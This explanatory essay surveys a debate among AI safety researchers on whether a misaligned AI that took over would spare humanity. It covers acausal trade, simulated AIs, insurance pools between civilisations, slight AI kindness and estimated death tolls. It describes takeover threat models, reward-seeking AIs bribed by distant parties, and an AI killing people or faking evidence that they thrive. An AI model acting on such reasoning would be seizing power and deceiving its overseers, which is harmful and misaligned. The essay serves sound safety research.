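Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought this was hard to reconcile with working on AI safety. Quantum chance affects who is born. If Soares's existence makes a takeover one part in ten billion less likely, changing who was born can affect humanity's prospects by trillions of times 2⁻⁷⁵. Chance could also spare him an illness, and Greenblatt estimated that the extra week of work would reduce the risk by about one part in ten trillion. Matolcsi argued that Soares would do more good by buying bed nets against malaria if his whole career could change humanity's prospects by no more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

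Soares answered that he had meant 2⁻⁷⁵ as the threshold for buying a star, not as an estimate for people alive today. He works on AI safety for the worlds where effort can make a difference. But if this world is doomed, he guesses that more than 75 quantum events would have to go differently from now on to save it. He readily agreed that 75 would probably be enough if they started fifty years ago, since many different people would have been born.

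This answer is sound but incomplete. A person's average effect includes their effect in hopeful worlds, so it is a poor guide to their effect in a hopeless one, which is why Greenblatt called his own calculation messy. And even if one branch in ten billion survived, the survivors would have to give up a hundred universes to save Earth at the rate above, so the trade requires a broader group of survivors.

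Survivors whose history diverged from ours earlier would be more common, but they would also have many more doomed worlds to save. Matolcsi replied that only the ratio of saved worlds to doomed ones matters. He also proposed simulating civilisations less competent than the survivors' own, or tampering with a simulated AI's reasoning so that it underestimated humanity's chances. A real AI that concluded humans had been hopeless would then have less reason to trust that conclusion. A more extreme version would alter the AI's understanding of mathematics and logic, so that even if it proved alignment was impossible, it couldn't conclude that its world was real. But these tricks don't give the survivors more resources. Greenblatt also thought that simulating weaker civilisations to raise the AI's estimate of being simulated would work only on AIs with a poor decision theory.

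### An insurance pool with aliens

Greenblatt proposed a broader arrangement. Suppose three inhabited planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control to a misaligned AI. Before anyone knows which planets will fail, the inhabitants agree that those who keep control will pay the misaligned AIs elsewhere to spare the rest. At least one planet keeps control seven times out of eight, so each planet's chance of extinction falls from a half to an eighth. If all three were certain to succeed or fail together, the agreement would achieve nothing.

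Soares compared humanity to a lifelong smoker who already has a large tumour and wants to join an insurance pool. He argued that more competent civilisations could think a little longer, realise they were not smokers and decline to pool with us. Greenblatt replied that this was the counterfactual mugging again, since all the civilisations would want to make the deal if they did not yet know how competent they were.

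Soares didn't dispute the principle, and he expects some competent civilisations to pay to rescue versions of themselves that failed, even if they never promised to. But he compared Greenblatt's deal to a contract that becomes void if the customer reads the fine print. An agent should accept such terms only if the deal is worth more than what it could learn by reading on. A civilisation's competence affects how well it thinks about everything, so he suspects it would lose more by ignoring its own competence than it would gain from the deal. A competent civilisation could also find better insurance, such as paying off an AI that a few of its own rogues might have launched.

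Greenblatt suggested a pool of civilisations that looked about as competent as ours. He thought that more than 0.1% of them would probably survive, even if alignment was quite hard. With *c* at 10⁻⁸, each survivor would have to give up about one part in 100,000 of its universe. Soares thought that failures might be much more strongly correlated than Greenblatt assumed. Every civilisation in our pool might fail at alignment, even if some very different civilisation could solve it.

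He also suspected that winners would find it easier to recreate the lost people in their own simulations than to pay the AI. Habryka and the commenter on Soares's essay who had worked through the paperclips and staples made similar points. But people who want their actual families to live might not accept copies elsewhere, and aliens who shared that view would still have a reason to pay the AI.

By the end of the exchange, Greenblatt thought kindness was more likely than insurance to save humans. He roughly guessed that insurance had a 35% chance of mattering given his own view of the risk and a 20% chance given Soares's, assuming kindness had not already achieved most of what insurance could.

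### What Soares conceded

Soares also doubted that survivors could find the right AIs to simulate. He compared their task to guessing the positions of gas particles that had started in one corner of a box and since spread out. A plausible arrangement is easy to describe, but hardly any such arrangement would lead back to the corner if time ran in reverse. Similarly, survivors might simulate AIs that seem plausible but almost never exist in any real branch. He thought that a real AI could therefore be confident that it was not in a simulation, and that the survivors would waste nearly all their payments.

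Matolcsi answered that the AI is just as ignorant of which worlds are real. Suppose half of all civilisations succeed and each of those runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. There are then two simulated AIs for every real one, so a young AI should think it has a two-thirds chance of being simulated. Learning the strength of gravity or the name of its creator doesn't change this if those details are equally likely whether it is real or simulated.

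He offered Soares a $100 bet, with judges to decide who was right. Soares accepted in principle, but conceded the point while they were privately working out the terms. He now agreed that simulators could watch for a nearby alien species about to launch a misaligned AI and use that real AI as their sample. Even if the simulators were very uncertain which AIs exist, misaligned AIs should accept the trade as long as the simulations were convincing and the simulated AIs' values didn't differ predictably from those of real ones. Soares called his own argument that simulators could not concentrate on sufficiently real AIs "straightforwardly incorrect".

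He did not concede that people should expect a pleasant rescue. He argued that if the simulators are dealing with a real alien species, they don't need to hide. Instead of secretly testing the AI and paying it two stars for giving its makers one, they can openly buy the makers from the AI for one star and give the makers another. The result is the same, and the AI is then selling its makers to local aliens.

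Soares had implied that hardly any of these buyers would be honouring an acausal contract. He withdrew that too, and granted that the share who would be is "not vanishingly small", but he still expects many to act on a whim. People who say they would rescue aliens don't usually add the condition that those aliens would have rescued humans, which sounds more like kindness than a contract. Other species may have stranger reasons for wanting human minds. He therefore expects any future that humans get after a takeover to be more weird than nice.

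Another reader kept defending the withdrawn argument. Soares agreed that fooling a superintelligence about whether its world was real would be hard in practice, and that simulators who failed would lose most of their purchasing power unless they used real aliens. Matolcsi still wanted some artificial simulations, because a real AI might discover that there were no friendly aliens within reach.

### AIs that respond to distant rewards

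Matolcsi had hoped for a better bargain with an AI that cared only about its own survival, its reward or some limited task. Simulators could guarantee such an AI's survival if it handed its world to an aligned successor. They would give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared the humans, and at most 25% if it harmed them unnecessarily. Greenblatt objected that other civilisations could make competing offers to the same AI, so the simulators would have to offer more for its cooperation. Matolcsi later agreed that this part of the plan would probably fail.

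Researchers have since treated this sort of responsiveness as a danger. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research linked to Matolcsi's post in *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026). A reward-seeker is an AI that tries to get a high score in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published a month earlier, discusses a broader class that includes reward-seekers. Such an AI might help a later AI take over because it expected a reward afterwards. *secret loyalties likely raise remote influenceability* describes reward-seekers that respond to any distant party who can credibly improve their reward. They could behave much like schemers without long-term goals of their own.

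Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* warns of a related weakness in AIs designed to care about what causes their observations, such as the programmers behind a series of keystrokes. A distant superintelligence might try to change what such an AI believes those causes are. Arbital recommends avoiding a contest with the distant superintelligence if at all possible.

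An AI that would accept ten planets from human survivors might also accept a better offer from somebody who wanted humans dead, possibly somebody nearby. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) points out that it would take few resources to satisfy many fitness-seeking AIs, so other misaligned AIs or people seeking power could easily win them over.

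## Would the AI spare humans if it cost almost nothing?

Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Soares that decision theory won't make a misaligned AI hand over half the universe. But in a comment on Soares's 2022 essay, he objected that this doesn't rule out the AI spending between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want, which could be enough to keep them alive. Greenblatt complained that the essay shifts to half the universe partway through, and that when Soares returns to tiny shares, he almost admits they are plausible. Soares does say in the essay that his numbers might be wrong and that the AI might give humanity "a few kilograms of computronium" (matter arranged for computing), though he guesses it would give nothing.

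Habryka defended Soares's essay in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. He thought Soares had meant only that game theory gives no new hope to people pessimistic about alignment, but granted that the essay should have had a section on payments from surviving branches. Matolcsi answered that a poll would show that most readers took the essay to mean that no clever decision theory will save them or their families if alignment fails.

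Nobody ran the poll, but Soares's essay does cover the case of a tiny share, since he argued that humans wouldn't get even one star. His argument is mainly about trade, though, and an AI that cared slightly about humans wouldn't need payment to spare them.

Matolcsi also objected to people who warn parents that AI will kill their children but wouldn't give up a hundred-millionth of the universe to save them. Habryka thought it would be more misleading to tell people that the AI would leave them alone, when it would still take nearly everything humanity could have had.

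### What sparing Earth would cost

Humans need a planet and some sunlight. Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose very little energy. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that Earth would freeze if the AI left no gap. Even a whole star is a negligible part of the reachable universe.

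The AI would probably lose more from delay. The quickest way to start settling space may be to turn Earth into a factory for probes, which would make it uninhabitable. As the universe expands, distant galaxies move out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in 5 billion of those reachable.

The AI could also lose territory to aliens expanding towards it. Matolcsi argues that the nearest are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise they would already have conquered Earth. He concludes that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of its territory. If rivals surrounded the AI at exactly that distance, it would lose about three parts in 100 million, because volume grows with the cube of distance, but this hardly changes the argument.

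Sparing humans might delay the AI by less than a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, guessed about a month, which is one part in 60 billion on Ord's figure. He thought views like Soares's, where a superintelligence develops new technology extremely fast, implied a delay of only hours or days. A day is one part in 1.8 trillion. Matolcsi suggested that the AI could build its factories on Mars. The AI might also need time to think before launching probes it could lose control of, in which case leaving Earth alone might delay it very little.

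Habryka was more concerned that living humans could endanger the AI's victory. If the AI holds back from using Earth, humans have longer to build a rival AI. Soares makes the same argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, and adds that taking humans apart sounds easier than monitoring them so closely that they could never succeed. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make the chance of serious trouble from humans much less than one in a billion. Another commenter thought that even having several superintelligent AIs police each human would take few resources.

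If sparing humans raised the AI's chance of losing everything by even one in a billion, that risk would be as bad for it as five years of delay, by Ord's figure. The total loss from sparing humans can stay below a billionth only if the AI's control is almost perfect, which is much more likely after it has secured its position than while it is taking over.

### Whether the AI would care slightly

An AI that was completely indifferent to humans would kill them even if sparing them took very few resources, because it would still gain something. Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* about an AI of this kind. It could take the energy in living things as well as the energy in sunlight. Humans couldn't count on being useful to it, either. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and people keep the remaining ones largely because they like them.

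Christiano replied that Soares had skipped the crucial question of whether the AI would care about humans even slightly. If sparing them takes so few resources, a very weak preference for doing so is enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

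Christiano developed this in the comments on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, another 2023 post by Soares. People care a little about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures have no power. AI models learn to imitate people, and their developers train them in conditions where being kind to humans is a good strategy. He saw no reason to be confident that nothing like human kindness would survive in a more powerful AI.

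Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on particular circumstances. Our ancestors had to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep track of them explicitly, and they used empathy to understand one another. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares observes that people can often tell when someone wants to make a deal with them but doesn't really care about them, so it helps to actually care. An AI could learn to get good results in training without any of this history.

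Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's list. If many separate circumstances each made humans a little kinder, then kindness has many possible sources, and other minds are likely to have some sources of their own. He was more impressed by the argument that evolution shaped human feelings while our ancestors were not very intelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter and might train the kindness out of it. But he thought this would happen only if kindness was a disadvantage in training.

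In September 2024, Yudkowsky argued against the idea that a superintelligence would leave Earth its sunlight simply because it had so much. He pointed out that Bernard Arnault, who was worth about $170 billion, doesn't hand $77 to anyone who asks, although $77 is roughly the same fraction of his fortune as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output. The comparison shows that having plenty doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to share. The AI might still have some other reason, since billionaires do give much larger fractions of their wealth to causes they care about.

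Soares's better objection is that slight concern for humans could take many forms, most of which wouldn't keep humans alive and well. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if he could spend the same $5 helping them develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might likewise find something close to human welfare that it liked better, such as an improved imitation of humanity.

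One commenter wished chickens well and would have spent a large part of their own money to end factory farming, but wouldn't have minded a future without chickens. Habryka expected that an AI that thought hard about its values would see no reason to favour the minds that happened to exist over better ones it could create.

Christiano answered that most people who wanted to help a weaker species would ask it what it wanted, learn that it didn't want to die, and not kill it. This is a good reply to the worry that helping humans is too complicated, because leaving them alone takes much less understanding than giving them an ideal future. But it assumes the AI cares about the wishes of actual humans, and Soares doubts an AI's concern would take that form.

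The exchange led Soares to think it slightly more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them to suit its preferences. He still guessed that they would end up dead, though he wasn't sure his confidence was above 90%.

If an AI cared about humans, that could also make things worse for them. Another commenter asked why an AI with a trace of human kindness wouldn't also have a trace of the human enjoyment of power, or of an enemy's suffering. The commenter thought they might, for selfish reasons, prefer that such an AI killed everyone. Christiano agreed that an AI could want things for humans that they would hate. He disputed only the claim that an AI would be indifferent enough to use humans for their atoms.

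One answer in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) points out that someone with a sliver of human kindness could be anyone from Buddha to Stalin. It also gives the example of a person who could kill a dog for meat to save their children from starvation. Most people would do it fairly readily, however fond they were of dogs, so an AI with a slight preference for human survival might still kill people when it had something important at stake.

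### Deaths during the takeover

The most important thing at stake would be the takeover itself. Suppose an AI values human survival as much as it values a billionth of the universe. If killing everyone raised its chance of gaining the universe by one in a million, that extra chance would be worth a thousand times as much to it as human survival. Matolcsi accepts that his simulation proposal can't prevent this. The AI might well use nuclear weapons on the United States if that made victory more likely, though it would have no reason to bomb Papua New Guinea for the sake of it.

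Christiano thinks war between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die. A lead of a few days adds almost nothing to the total resources that AIs can eventually reach, but it might determine which AI gets them. An AI competing for such a lead might wreck Earth's climate through rapid industrial growth, or seize what humans need to live. A weaker AI might carry out threats to make humans back down, or kill them because it couldn't otherwise be sure of controlling them.

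Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he doesn't anticipate long fights over resources. If he is right, the AI has less need to kill people to win, and their survival depends more on whether it cares about them afterwards.

Greenblatt has pointed out that acausal payments, such as those from an insurance pool, might also fail at this stage. The AI gives up the most by sparing humans during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant civilisations would reward. But he adds that an AI that needed human allies for a while might avoid killing too many people.

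### Estimates of the death toll

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Greenblatt expects that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive will die on average, with around a 25% chance of extinction. He counts it as death if an AI uploads people's minds or rewires their brains in ways they wouldn't accept on reflection.

Soares thinks it about 85% likely that AIs in control would have at least a small reason to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because somebody else would pay them. He gives a 20% chance that a small reason wouldn't be enough. The AIs might be so impatient that even a month's delay seemed a large loss, or they might be in an industrial race with one another. They might also never get round to sparing humans, as people and organisations often fail to act on very minor priorities. Together, these figures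 give about a 70% chance that the AIs would have a small reason and that it would be enough.

Greenblatt also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would have a much stronger reason to spare humans, and some chance that they wouldn't want rapid industrial growth at all. Adjusting for both gives him the estimate in the first row below.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
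|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth after the takeover | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction of people die |
| A wish to kill people or drastically alter them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if industrial growth doesn't cause extinction | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is about 22%, which Greenblatt rounds up to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects around 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is about 51% overall (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35). He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and doesn't think moderate disagreements about the numbers should change what people do.

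The 85% figure affects the result most. One reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put it at no more than 10–15%, with about 1% for preferences acquired in training, 1% for payments from surviving branches, and 5–10% for present or future trade with aliens. The reader argued that developers who could make an AI care about real humans would have solved so much of alignment that the AI probably wouldn't take over. With 12% instead of 85%, Greenblatt's method would give a nearly 90% chance that industrial growth killed most people. The estimates differ mainly because Greenblatt and the reader disagree about the AI's motives, and hardly at all because of what the AI would give up by sparing humans.

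Yudkowsky and Soares take the pessimistic view of those motives in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also published in September 2025. They argue that current methods will give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives, which produce good behaviour in training but lead to catastrophe once the AIs are more powerful. When the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he said yes, if developers built it with anything like modern methods and today's understanding of AI.

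Carlsmith takes this concern seriously in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, but finds it less worrying than they do. The comparison with evolution is also imperfect. Natural selection favoured creatures that spread their genes, but those creatures had no concept of genetic fitness to pursue. An AI trained on human writing does have human concepts, and its preferences might form around them. That makes some concern for humans more plausible, but the AI still might not care about the people already alive.

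Others have suggested that even an uncaring AI might keep humans alive to protect its reputation. If it later met powerful aliens, the survival of its makers would be evidence that it could restrain itself. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs might not need such evidence, because they could inspect each other's minds or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. A defender of the reputation argument replied that an AI would take a serious risk by opening its mind to a stranger that might be stronger. But the defender had no strong answer to the objection that the AI might use fewer resources by killing everyone and faking the evidence that they were thriving.

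A later response to Greenblatt questions whether the AI would weigh costs in this way. It might, for example, run a physics experiment whose results upset its whole understanding of the world, and then set out to kill everyone even at great cost to itself. The response gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people, largely on the view that a takeover may well not happen. If one does happen, the response estimates an expected death toll of about 89% of people.
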